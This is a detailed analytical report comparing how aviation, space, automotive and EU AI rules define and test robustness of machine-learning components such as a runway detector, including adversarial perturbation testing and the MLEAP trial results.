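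For small perturbations, testers usually calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the error. They nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the error, recalculate and repeat, without exceeding δ. These changes add up, whereas random noise mostly cancels out. If changing one pixel by one grey level shifts the reported offset by a thousandth of a millimetre, changing a million pixels by 3 levels each can shift it by 3 m.

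A change of this size does not move the runway, so the correct response is either the same as before, within the tolerance, or a warning. Testers report the share of images for which the search found no failure, along with δ and the number of steps. This share is an upper bound, because a more thorough search might find failures that this one missed. Adversarial cases in the broader sense, such as a straight road beside the airport, have no δ. Testers think of these cases themselves or search for them in simulated scenes.

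Critics can fairly object that a pattern coordinated across a million pixels will never arise by chance, so a model's failure on one is weak evidence that it is unsafe in service. Durand and colleagues also think an attacker is unlikely to be able to interfere with how images form across an airport. They still want applicants to consider small variations in the input, because these occur in normal operation too.

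A simple example shows how the artificial pattern and the ordinary variation can be connected. Suppose that a model tells runway from grass by adding up the brightness of 10,000 pixels. Runway pixels are on average one grey level brighter than grass pixels, and all pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 20. The two sums then differ by 10,000 on average, and each has a standard deviation of 2,000. A threshold halfway between the averages is 2.5 standard deviations from each, so the model is right 99.4% of the time. An adversarial search finds that darkening every pixel by one level gives a runway the typical sum of grass, and accuracy on runways drops to 0.6%. A replacement camera with a slightly shorter exposure would have the same effect without any attacker. Nobody would have written a requirement about this change, because nobody intended the model to rely on such a faint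 difference.

### What retraining on adversarial inputs gains and costs

Developers can add the failures to the training data, or build the search into training. In the second case, the training procedure looks for the parameters w that minimise the loss L, the penalty for error, under the worst perturbation r it can find for each example:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\| \le \delta} L\big(f_w(x + r),\, y\big)\Big].$$

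In the example, this would make the model rely less on the faint difference in brightness and more on features that a change of one grey level cannot hide. Suppose that painted markings, 100 levels brighter than the asphalt, are visible in 97% of runway images. A model that relies on them finds 97% of runways with or without the attack. Accuracy under attack rises from 0.6% to 97%, but accuracy on ordinary images falls from 99.4% to 97%, because the model no longer uses the faint brightness difference, which was usually right but easy to disrupt. The loss is worst where the markings are hard to see, for instance under snow, so retraining against one adverse condition could weaken the detector in another.

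This trade-off depends on the size of δ. In the verification competition, the networks trained to be provably stable were clearly less accurate when they had to withstand eight grey levels instead of two. Choosing a large δ as a precaution can therefore reduce safety on ordinary approaches. Training also takes longer, because with a ten-step search each update of the model requires about eleven passes through the network and back instead of one.

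Adding individual failures to the training data takes less work but achieves less. If developers retrain the detector on images of the road beside the airport, it may stop mistaking that road for a runway but still report an offset from a canal. If the old search finds no failures after retraining, they know only that this search no longer works on this model. They need to run a different search, or the same one from new starting points, before they claim that the weakness is gone.

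## Do other standards divide robustness in the same way?

Only the European handbook on machine learning in space divides robustness in nearly the same way as EASA. Other bodies use the same words for different properties or divide robustness differently, for example between known and unknown situations or between accidents and attacks. Many of these differences are only in wording, but some determine whether the developers of a runway detector would have to run a particular test.

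### The same words for different properties

The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers neural networks in every industry and consists of an overview, a part on formal methods and a part on statistical methods. In the overview, ISO (2021) defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". EASA's definition covers only foreseeable conditions, which are all the conditions in which engineers assume the system will operate, including emergencies. Taken literally, ISO's definition is impossible to meet, since no camera-based detector works with a covered lens. The definitions differ less in practice, because developers who follow ISO's workflow first state which robustness goals they will test.

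ISO published part 2 in 2023. The finished text is behind a paywall, but in the public sample of the draft, ISO (2022) defines stability as the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. ISO adds that stability means not responding when the change is noise, and sensitivity means responding when the change is informative.

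EASA's formula doesn't make this distinction, which matters in thick fog. In the earlier invented example, fog left a contrast of only 0.3 grey levels between runway paint and asphalt at 2,000 m. If it faded the rest of the scene as much, images taken 5 m to the left and 5 m to the right of the centreline would differ by less than one level at every pixel. With δ at 3 levels and ε at 0.10 m, a stable detector that doesn't withhold the offset must report nearly the same value for both images, so it will be more than 4.95 m wrong on at least one of them. ISO's wording makes clear that the detector should respond to this change, but it doesn't explain how to separate information from noise when the information is the smaller of the two.

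The draft of part 3 (ISO, 2025) changes both definitions. Stability becomes the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations", and sensitivity includes keeping the output within a certain neighbourhood. If ε is 0.10 m and noise moves the reported offset from 2.00 m to 2.04 m, the detector is stable in EASA's sense. It isn't stable under part 3, because its output has changed, but it could meet a sensitivity requirement with the same ε. For a model that outputs only "runway" or "no runway", EASA's and part 3's definitions give the same result.

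Strict invariance suits some perturbations and not others. One of ISO's examples is to swap neighbouring letters in a text and check that the output stays the same. Another is to rotate or mirror an image and make the same check. That would be a bad test for the runway detector, since an aircraft 2.00 m left of the centreline in the original image is 2.00 m right of it in the mirror image.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses "sensitivity" to mean the measured change in output for a given change in input. This definition sets no tolerance, so the applicant has to supply one as a requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists sensitivity among six characteristics that the FAA has described in meetings with industry. The other five are precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence and completeness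 of the data.

The terms "local" and "global" cause more confusion because ECSS and ISO define them differently. European space agencies and companies wrote ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) together, drawing on the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. It defines local robustness as giving equivalent responses to similar inputs, and global robustness as performing the intended function despite abnormal or unknown inputs. ISO calls a property local if it holds around one sample input and global if it holds for all possible inputs. A supplier who claims "global robustness" may therefore have tested the detector in fog at ten airports, or may have proved a limit on the effect of noise without using any foggy images.

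These differences are harmless if developers write down the formula, the perturbations and the tolerance. A certificate with only the word "stable" or "robust" is of little use outside the standard that defines the word.

### Different places to draw the line

In part 3, ISO distinguishes robustness within the domain the system is meant for from robustness outside it. For a system meant to recognise German as spoken in Germany, coping with background speech or a poor microphone is in-domain robustness, while coping with Austrian German is out-of-distribution robustness. Camera noise and permitted haze would both count as in-domain for the runway detector, although EASA checks them under separate objectives.

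EASA treats data as out-of-distribution if it falls outside the distribution of the training data, even if it is still within the domain. ISO's draft is less consistent. It covers data with a different distribution under out-of-distribution robustness, but it also discusses distribution shift in the subclause on in-domain robustness. The inconsistency matters because an organisation must document which kind of robustness it is assessing.

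A system can fail ISO's out-of-distribution test without receiving any new kind of input. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women, when 80% of its users are men. Suppose it recognises 95% of men's sentences and 85% of women's. Its average then rises from 90% to 93%, and would fall to 87% if 80% of its users were women, although no user's recognition rate has changed. EASA's operational design domain could also cover this change in the mix of users, because it includes the distributions of parameters as well as their ranges.

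The FAA also divides model behaviour by the operational design domain. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it calls a model's output intended behaviour for inputs inside the domain and unintended behaviour for inputs outside it. It also expects the data used to build the model to cover all valid inputs. If the domain includes fog, those data have to include fog, so developers can't treat fog as an extra condition to try once the detector works in clear air.

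Road-vehicle engineers start from the hazard. ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality. ECSS quotes ISO's definition of this as the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficiencies in what a system is meant to do, or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The full standard is behind a paywall, but its scope statement is public and its basic scheme is well known. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They try to make known hazardous scenarios safe, and to discover unknown ones so that they can deal with those too.

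A triggering condition is the feature of a scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour. For example, a low sun might blind the camera of an automatic braking system, which then fails to detect a pedestrian. Engineers could add a radar or switch the function off in strong glare. They would then retest the known scenario and use road trials and varied simulations to look for other hazardous scenarios. The analysis also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver watching a film because the car has been keeping to its lane.

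This approach treats noise as one possible triggering condition, so small input changes don't need a separate check. Suppose noise moves the runway detector's offset by 0.20 m, but the total error never exceeds the 0.50 m that the landing function can tolerate. With ε set to 0.10 m, the detector fails EASA's stability condition, but in this example there is no hazard to address under ISO 21448. EASA's approach is better at exposing erratic behaviour early, but it requires effort on harmless fluctuations that the hazard-based approach avoids.

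Unknown scenarios also take many hours of driving to find. Under the 3/n rule, a claim of at most one hazardous event in 100,000 hours of driving requires about 300,000 representative hours without one. Simulation can reduce the hours needed on the road, but only to the extent that its results match real driving.

ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is an interim document that can later become a full standard. According to its public scope, ISO/PAS 8800 covers risks from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. It therefore covers both the kind of insufficiencies in ISO 21448 and the kind of faults in ISO 26262, the older standard on functional safety.

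### Faults inside the model

In EASA's stability formula the input changes and the model stays the same. In space, radiation can flip a bit in the computer's memory and thereby change the model itself. If w are the original parameters and w′ the parameters after such a fault, the corresponding condition is

$$\|f_{w'}(x) - f_w(x)\| < \varepsilon.$$

A single bit flip can change a weight drastically, depending on the number format. If the computer stores a weight of 0.5 as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit whole-number format, a flip changes the stored value by at most 128 steps out of 255. A detector could therefore pass every test of noise and fog and still fail after a bit flip because of its number format.

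ECSS distinguishes robustness from resilience, the ability to continue operating after an error or fault. It suggests deliberately flipping bits in the model's parameters to see how performance suffers, and protecting the system with several models that vote. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million possible single-bit flips, so testers would normally have to sample them. ISO, by contrast, notes in its overview of neural networks that its definition of robustness is broad enough to include hardware failure. An applicant who moves evidence from one framework to the other needs to check whether anyone has tested for hardware faults.

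### How much evidence is enough?

In part 3, ISO describes two kinds of test that come close to EASA's two checks. For a targeted assessment, testers apply a known perturbation and compare the model's outputs before and after, often without needing to know the correct answers. To measure a drop in performance, they score the model under normal and abnormal conditions, which usually requires knowing the correct answers. ISO considers the first approach especially useful for in-domain stability and sensitivity, and the second for out-of-distribution robustness.

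Under a targeted assessment, the system counts as robust if the share of failed tests stays below a threshold. This criterion is weaker than EASA's formula, but testers can use sampling to support a claim that the system meets it.

The rule for performance drops can pass a worse detector and fail a better one. Suppose the permitted drop is 5 percentage points. A detector that finds 70% of runways in clear air and 68% in fog passes, while one that finds 99% in clear air and 90% in fog fails, although it is much better in both conditions. Developers would need a minimum score in fog as well as a maximum drop, and to set that minimum they would have to answer EASA's question of whether the behaviour is acceptable.

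ISO asks organisations to set thresholds before the assessment and justify them. Organisations that haven't set them at the start of the project may do so during development, based on a baseline measurement. EASA's deadline is earlier, before training starts, which leaves less room to fit the threshold to the model. Neither ISO nor EASA gives numerical values for the thresholds.

Some of ISO's other methods provide weaker evidence. ISO says that estimates based on the curvature of a model's outputs are suitable only for comparing models, not for judging one model on its own. It also suggests that low Shannon entropy, which means that a model concentrates its predictions on one answer, indicates robustness. But a model can have low entropy and still be wrong, as when a network confidently labels every foggy image "no runway", including those that show one.

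Reachability is a useful addition that concerns sequences of inputs instead of separate images. If a system estimated an aircraft's sideways movement from frame to frame, noise might add 0.09 m to each estimate. Every frame would pass with ε at 0.10 m, but after 20 frames the errors could add up to 1.8 m. However, ISO's named properties don't include the stability of the learning algorithm, which EASA checks under LM-11. Part 3 mentions retraining on resampled data only among its methods for preparing data sets.

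Part 3 is not yet an international standard. According to ISO, voting on the draft had closed by 28 April 2026, and a final draft is now awaiting formal approval. The wording discussed here comes from the December 2025 draft and may have changed.

ECSS lets developers choose the tests that fit the mission. The options include tests on critical subsets of the data, tests with unfamiliar inputs and statistical searches for rare failures. ECSS also advises developers to consider how ageing affects sensor noise. If the noise of the runway camera doubled over its life, a δ based on measurements of the camera when new would be too small. The handbook is guidance and excludes Category A, the most critical software.

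Aviation has two competing ideas of what the evidence should be about. The FAA works from individual applications. An applicant proposes evidence for a particular function, and the two sides record an agreed method in an Issue Paper, as they did for a cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA expects requirements based on its six characteristics and evidence that the deployed system meets them. Working case by case lets the FAA match the evidence to the risk, but the next applicant can't be sure that the same evidence will be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that regulators publish papers for common uses.

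The other idea is to control the development process. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard for this, ED-324/ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the FAA is concerned about its emphasis on process instead of the deployed product. But the draft includes a check that the implemented model still performs like the trained one. The committee's public slides describe scope and process but don't define stability or robustness, so we can't tell from them whether developers will have to check the two separately.

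The standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee was still dealing with about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more until mid-September. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still lists the standard as under development. EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The delay matters because, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA was already worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its AI rules.

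SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue of their forthcoming standard to supervised models that don't learn in service. They allow assurance level C or below for aircraft, and software assurance level 2 and assurance level 3 for air traffic systems. EASA initially excludes both of those air traffic levels. Unless one side changes its limits, the developer of an air traffic system could follow the whole standard and still not qualify under EASA's limits.

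### Is an attack a safety matter or a security matter?

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act separates accidents from attacks. Under paragraph 4, providers must make high-risk systems "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and may use backups or fail-safe plans to do so. Under paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, they must protect the system against unauthorised people exploiting its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. These attacks include poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

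Paragraph 4 doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones, so camera noise, fog and a flipped bit could all fall under it. The difference from EASA's scheme is greatest for adversarial inputs, which EASA treats as a matter for both safety tests and information security. ISO includes adversarial robustness in in-domain robustness, and measures it by how often a model misclassifies inputs that have been perturbed by up to a fixed size. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, and SAE International and EUROCAE leave information security out of the first issue of their standard. EUROCAE plans a separate report on information security.

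This choice can change which tests developers run. A security team normally asks who could carry out an attack and how. If the runway camera is connected directly to a sealed computer, the team may reasonably conclude that nobody can alter a million pixels by one grey level each, and skip the search for such a pattern. ECSS also recommends judging the feasibility of each attack before deciding what to do about it. But the search can also reveal a weakness that a replacement camera would expose without any attacker, as in the earlier example of runway and grass. If the safety team has left adversarial inputs to the security team, both teams may miss that weakness.

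It therefore makes sense to run the search for safety reasons whenever a model relies on images, and to share the results with the security team. However, safety tests won't find every attack. Someone who poisons the training data could teach the detector to report a false offset whenever a particular symbol appears beside the runway. Tests with noise and fog would be very unlikely to reveal this, so the data also needs security controls.

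Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars. The Act requires the EU to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when making rules for those sectors, which for aviation happens through EASA's rulemaking. The EU has postponed the duties for the systems that Article 15 does cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

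The Act sets no numerical level of robustness. To fill in the detail, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one standard on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and another on cybersecurity (prEN 18282), which keeps the division in Article 15. In October 2025 they aimed to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Providers who follow such a standard can be legally presumed to comply, but only once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC had already adopted ISO's neural-network overview in December 2023, but it only gives background on methods and sets no level for a provider to meet.

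| Text | Small input changes | Adverse conditions | Attacks | Evidence | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | Stability | Robustness in adverse conditions | Safety and information security | Test cases for each objective | Guidance; binding rules proposed |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Stability or sensitivity | In-domain or out-of-distribution robustness | In-domain robustness | Proofs, or statistical tests against thresholds | Parts 1 and 2 published; part 3 a final draft |
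| ED-324/ARP6983 | Not defined in public slides | Not defined in public slides | Outside the first issue | Objectives for the development process | Draft; target 31 December 2026 |
| FAA policy | Sensitivity | Behaviour inside and outside the domain | Not among the six characteristics | Agreed for each project | In use, case by case |
| ECSS handbook | Local robustness | Global robustness | Considered for each application | Developers choose from a range of tests | Guidance, published 2024 |
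| ISO 21448 | Possible triggering conditions | Known and unknown hazardous scenarios | Out of scope | Tests of known scenarios and searches for unknown ones | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Possible cause of insufficient outputs | Possible cause of insufficient outputs | Not named in the public scope | Extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI | Published 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Errors and inconsistencies | Errors and inconsistencies | Cybersecurity | No numerical level; European standards in preparation | Duties start December 2027 and August 2028 |

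## What have trials on aviation systems shown?

From May 2022 to May 2024, the MLEAP research project tried out EASA's stability and robustness objectives on three aviation functions and three simpler examples. EASA commissioned the project, and the EU paid €1.475 million for it. The results are in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), although the opinions in it are the contractors', not the agency's. The trials on small models produced clear results. With the larger models, the team often couldn't complete a test, and several of these models performed poorly even on ordinary inputs.

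### The systems and the methods

The contractors were Airbus Protect (a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus), the French national testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a software company that sells Saimple, a tool for formally verifying neural networks. The team used Saimple for the proofs on its largest models and named it as an example of the industrial tool that developers need if they want one tool for every application. Numalis therefore had a commercial interest in the outcome, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the work.

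One aviation function transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong. Another finds dents and lightning strikes in photographs of an aircraft's fuselage, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third, ACAS Xu, tells drones which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. None of the three uses a camera to guide an aircraft. The simpler examples were a classifier that spots craters for a space lander, a detector of cars and pedestrians, and a classifier of heart rhythms.

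Besides formal methods and statistical tests, the team considered empirical methods, which depend largely on human judgement, for example in field trials or when experts decide whether an output is acceptable. It didn't try these, because they need a lot of human work and are hard to scale up.

### Retraining with less data

To check the stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11), the team removed some of the training data, retrained the model and measured its accuracy. The crater classifier is a small network trained on about 1,000 greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its accuracy on the training images started at about 97%. As the team removed more images, it swung by up to 20 percentage points, often falling sharply and then recovering almost completely.

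In one of these swings, accuracy dropped after the team had removed about 10% of the images. The craters removed just before the drop were mostly seen from directly above. Accuracy recovered at about 12%, after the team had also removed craters seen at a shallower angle. The team concluded that the network had formed two subclasses of crater and did badly when one outnumbered the other. Developers can therefore record the viewing angle of each image and balance the training data accordingly.

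The heart-rhythm results are harder to interpret. The team trained a model on 50,000 recordings from each of five classes, then removed one recording per class and retrained it. Accuracy on the test data rose or fell by about 10 points. The team interpreted this as evidence that training is sensitive to the data, even when the data set is large. Differences in the random starting values seem a more likely cause, since removing five recordings out of 250,000 would rarely matter that much. The team does not describe retraining models on identical data for comparison, which would have separated the two effects.

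A full training run of the damage detector took four days, so the team repeated only the fine-tuning, which takes a few minutes. In this final stage, a network already trained on 330,000 everyday photographs is trained further on 3,695 aircraft images. Precision for dents visible in ordinary light stayed at around 55% even when the team removed more than 60% of the aircraft images. Precision for dents visible only under a lamp started at about 10% and rose sharply after the team had removed more than half of the images. Every run started from the same pre-trained network, so these results don't show what would happen if developers repeated the longer first stage.

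The team couldn't run the check on the speech model. The network has 317 million parameters and didn't fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory on the server's graphics processor. On the ordinary processor, a single training run would have taken an estimated 2,000 days. At that speed, the 59 successful retrainings needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 5% would take more than 320 years. A version with 95 million parameters took 10 hours to train, but it got nearly every word wrong, so its stability didn't matter.

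A company that builds such a model has better computers than this server, but the difficulty is greater for anyone checking the company's work. The team notes that an auditor might need access to the company's computers or an equally expensive set.

### Proofs for images and speech

To assess the stability of the trained model (LM-12), the team first let every pixel of the crater images change at once. It tried two bounding methods, which enclose the network's possible outputs in different geometric shapes. When each pixel could change by one grey level, the more precise method proved the label stable for 1,212 of 1,312 images, and the less precise method for 1,129. When each pixel could change by two levels, the totals fell to 157 and 72.

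Some proofs may be missing because the bounds were loose, and an adversarial search could have found some of the real failures. EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024), the slides from the project's closing event, lists a comparison with adversarial search as future work.

Results were better for defects that a camera in space would produce. Gamma rays can leave bright streaks on an image, so the team let only the pixels along a streak change. It proved the label stable for 99.8% of the images when those pixels could change by up to 15 grey levels, and for 50% when they could change by up to the full 255 levels. At the full range, the figure was 68% for one class and 25% for the other. Halos, which come from light reflected in the lens, cover a larger area, and stability was harder to prove for them. The team proved it for 84% of images at a halo intensity of 1 and for 33% at an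 intensity of 10.

Limiting the disturbance to its physical shape therefore makes proofs feasible for much stronger disturbances. However, each proof assumes that the streak is in a particular place, while the lander's operational design domain allows any number of streaks anywhere in the image.

The streaks are also hard to classify in EASA's scheme. The team counts these results as evidence of stability (LM-12) in the final report, but of robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13) in the closing slides. Either choice is defensible, because a streak affects few pixels but may change them completely.

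The damage detector has more than 21 million parameters. To make the proofs faster, the team replaced its activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, with one made of two straight lines. On a small test set, average precision for dents in ordinary light rose from 52% to 80%, but for dents under a lamp it fell from 67% to 15%. To get credit for the proofs, an applicant would have to put the simplified detector into service and either accept the lower precision under a lamp or fix it.

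The team analysed 48 photographs in which the detector had drawn 105 boxes, 61 of them with the right label. The analysis allowed each pixel to change by about one level within a patch slightly larger than each box. Every box was stable, including the 44 with the wrong label. The boxes were typically 40 to 50 pixels wide, so the disturbed area was a small part of the photograph. Each analysis took about half an hour. With larger changes, the bounds were too loose to be useful.

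The analysis also showed which boxes were worth checking again. The detector gives each box a score for how likely it is to contain an object. In one photograph, the score of a confident detection stayed between 0.9296 and 0.9297 under the disturbance, while the score of a doubtful one ranged from 0.4477 to 0.4616. The team saw the same pattern across the other boxes but wanted further study to confirm it.

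Instability also helped to find errors in the heart-rhythm data. Several of the recordings for which the classifier was unstable had the wrong label, for instance because an expected wave was missing from the heartbeat. A company that can't prove enough for certification could still use this kind of analysis to clean up its training data.

The team believed it was the first to apply formal methods to speech. It allowed a little noise at every instant of a recording and checked whether the same words still appeared in the transcript. They did at every noise level it tried, but the hardware reached its limit before the team could find the level at which the words would change. The test usefully demonstrates the technique, but a few stable words from one recording provide almost no evidence about the stability of the whole system.

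### Blur, bright light and fast speech

For robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13), the team worked with models that fell well short of their targets even on ordinary inputs. The original damage detector reached an average precision of 62% for dents, against a target of 95%, and 41% for lightning strikes. It found 7 of the 11 lightning strikes in the test set, but with so few strikes, the 95% confidence interval for the share it finds runs from about 31% to 89%. A newer network later reached an average precision of 89% for dents, still below the target.

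The team then applied blur, motion blur, random noise and brightening to 522 test photographs, each at increasing strength. Most strengths of blur sharply reduced the detector's performance on dents in ordinary light. For dents under a lamp, blur reduced performance to about 30%, where it levelled off. At high enough strengths, motion blur and brightening made the results very poor in both kinds of light.

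Whether the detector failed these tests depends on which photographs its domain includes. The closing slides limit the domain to photographs with "acceptable lighting and blur conditions", but the published results include no numerical limits. Strong motion blur may be outside the domain, in which case the system should reject the photograph and ask the inspector to take another. The team measured only detection performance, so the trial doesn't show whether the system could recognise an unusable photograph.

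The difference between the two kinds of dent suggests that a maintenance organisation could require inspectors to use a lamp for every photograph. The lamp's light changes shape when it falls on a dent, which gives the network an additional visual cue. This requirement would narrow the domain to conditions in which the detector performs better.

In the speech tests, the team simulated a controller talking faster by shortening 3,595 recordings in steps of 5%, up to 45%. It measured the word error rate of two systems, Kaldi and Wav2Vec. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Both systems performed relatively well until the recordings were about 25% shorter, after which Kaldi's error rate rose faster.

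The team also tested Kaldi on speakers with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents, all from the same collection of simulated air traffic conversations. The word error rates were 91%, 88% and 90%, respectively. Since the rates are almost equal, the cause may be something other than accent, such as the collection's sound quality or vocabulary. Testing speakers with a familiar accent, recorded in the same way, would have helped to settle this. The stated requirement also covers French and Chinese accents, so at least the German speakers were outside it.

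Combining an accent with fast speech created a corner case, in which the error rate for German speakers rose from about 91% to 97%. The increase was small only because the error rate was already so high.

### Collision avoidance with a handful of numbers

ACAS Xu is much easier to test. According to EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023), its inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they lose vertical separation. Large tables specify the best of five possible actions for each situation, and 45 small neural networks, each with five numbers as input, replace the tables. Testers can check the networks' advice against the right answer for every table entry.

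The team used Nnenum, a tool that passes whole sets of inputs through a network at once, to check ten safety properties, each covering a certain range of inputs. Nnenum proved seven and found counterexamples to the other three, including 35 to one property. A small input space allows the tool to reach a definite answer, whether or not the network is safe.

Engineers need more than a counterexample, because another part of the system has to take over in any region where the networks give bad advice. Nnenum doesn't show where the safe region ends, which the team noted as a limitation of the tool.

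The team considered separate tests of edge and corner cases unnecessary for ACAS Xu. The domain is small and completely defined, so a proof for the whole domain also covers its rare parts. The argument is sound, and being able to use it is a major advantage of having few inputs. But it doesn't apply to these results, because three of the ten properties failed and all ten together cover only parts of the domain.

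The team was also wrong to argue that the networks meet the stability objective almost automatically because they are linear. The networks consist of many linear pieces, and a linear function can be very steep. For example, f(x) = 1,000x changes by 1 when x changes by 0.001. Someone still has to calculate the slopes and compare the result with ε, although this is far more practical with five inputs than with a million.

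| | Damage detection | Speech transcription | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Photographs | Sound recordings | Five numbers per network |
| Possible result of an error | Missed damage | Misunderstood instruction | Collision |
| Stability of the learning algorithm | Fine-tuning only | Retraining not feasible on the project's server | Not tested, because the team received trained networks |
| Stability of the trained model | All boxes stable for changes of about one level nearby; no useful result beyond that | Stable words at the noise levels tried | Seven safety properties proved, three violated |
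| Robustness in adverse conditions | Large losses from blur and brightening | Large losses from fast speech; about 90% of words wrong with three accents | No separate tests |

### Why a cruise-level adviser is easier to approve than a landing camera

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function is a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilots. It has a small input space and low criticality. The FAA has agreed to a means of compliance for it, which establishes what evidence the company needs but not whether the function passes.

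Suppose, for example, that such a network had four inputs: the aircraft's weight, its current altitude, the air temperature and the wind. With 100 values for each, there would be 100 million combinations, which a computer running 10,000 per second would finish in under three hours. Formal tools could then cover the gaps between these values. Neither step is feasible for images from a landing camera, because the input space is far larger.

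Adverse conditions are also simpler to define. Four inputs have only 16 combinations in which every input is at one end of its range, such as a heavy aircraft in very warm air. A range check can reject an impossible weight or a missing temperature, though it doesn't help with fog in an image. If a conventional performance calculation can supply the right altitude, testers can check each recommendation against it without sending an aircraft into bad weather.

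Low criticality also helps, but by reducing how much the applicant has to prove. A poor recommendation might waste fuel, but the pilots can ignore it, and they normally need permission from air traffic control before they change altitude. The applicant may therefore be able to justify a higher failure rate, which takes far fewer failure-free trials to support.

The visual landing guidance case in EASA's Concept Paper is at the other extreme and is the closest to the runway detector. The system is meant for daylight approaches in good visibility, so dense fog lies outside its domain, but low sun, glare, wet runways and unfamiliar markings lie within it. MLEAP's results suggest that formal methods are far from covering such a system. For the damage detector, the methods worked for changes of about one grey level in a small patch, whereas noise in a landing camera affects every pixel of every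 frame.

An approval would be more informative than another research trial, because the applicant would have had to agree on pass marks with the regulator. EASA's AI programme manager expected a traffic-detection system to be certified early in 2026, but it is unclear whether that has happened. The system therefore can't yet be cited as evidence that a regulator has accepted any particular robustness test.

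### What MLEAP recommended and what EASA made of it

The team recommended statistical methods for the learning algorithm and formal methods for the trained model's stability. For adverse conditions, it recommended statistical methods and suggested that experts also construct especially dangerous scenarios that only a person would think of. Developers should list the disturbances they expect in the operational design domain, increase the strength of each until performance starts to fall, and use the results to improve the training data.

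Adding altered copies of images to the training data is a common way to make a model more robust, but it doesn't help against every disturbance. In an experiment on small pictures of clothing, adding copies rotated by up to 10 degrees helped the model cope with small rotations and keep more of its accuracy when training data was removed. However, it hardly improved robustness to random noise, and performance got worse when the altered copies outnumbered the originals. Developers therefore need to choose alterations that match the disturbance they are worried about.

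Galibert and colleagues claim too much when they conclude that the results verify that EASA's requirements on stability and robustness are applicable. The team ran no separate tests of adverse conditions on the three simpler examples or on ACAS Xu, and it couldn't check the learning algorithm for speech or ACAS Xu. The project's robustness work addressed the objectives for the trained model, not IMP-09 and IMP-10, so it provides little basis for judging whether the evidence would still hold after the model is converted for a flight computer.

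EASA was more cautious at the closing event. It accepted that formal methods are usable for stability but said they remain limited in scale. It considered statistical methods the most straightforward, though they take a lot of preparation and work poorly with large inputs, and it expected empirical methods to still be judged case by case. It also planned to clarify LM-11, the objective that had caused the most practical trouble. It would be most useful to clarify whether an applicant may repeat only the fine-tuning, as the team did for the damage detector, and whether evidence from a smaller model counts when the full one is too expensive to retrain.

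## Does passing one kind of test say anything about the other?

A runway detector that reports 0.00 m for every image is useless but perfectly stable, because no disturbance can change its output. If it also warned on every image, it would pass the tests in adverse conditions without using the camera. Passing either kind of test therefore means little unless the applicant also shows that the detector is accurate and rarely warns without cause.

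### Why no classifier can be stable everywhere

A classifier that labels both the runway and the meadow correctly must change its answer somewhere along the chain of small edits between them, so it can't be stable there.

A numerical output can have the same problem. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways 300 m apart, and the detector reports the offset from the nearer one (its numbers are still invented). Halfway between the runways, a tiny change in the image switches the answer from 150 m right of one to 150 m left of the other, which is a bigger change than any usable ε allows.

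The usual fixes weaken the requirement near the boundary, and each has a drawback. One is a margin, where developers require the two classes to be at least 2δ apart and place the model's boundary in the middle of the gap, so that every correctly labelled image is at least δ from it. This works only if there is a gap. There may be one between clear pictures of runways and clear pictures of meadows, but a runway that slowly disappears into fog passes through every intermediate stage. To create a gap there, developers would have to remove those stages from the operational design domain.

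Developers can instead exclude a band around the boundary. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), would require a classifier to be robust for all inputs except at its decision boundaries. The band has to surround the true boundary between the classes, which someone must define without using the model. A classifier fails to be locally robust at an image exactly when its own boundary passes within δ of that image, so a band of width δ around that boundary would exclude every failure. Even with the true boundary, the excluded images are the ones where the runway is barely visible and the crew most needs a reliable answer.

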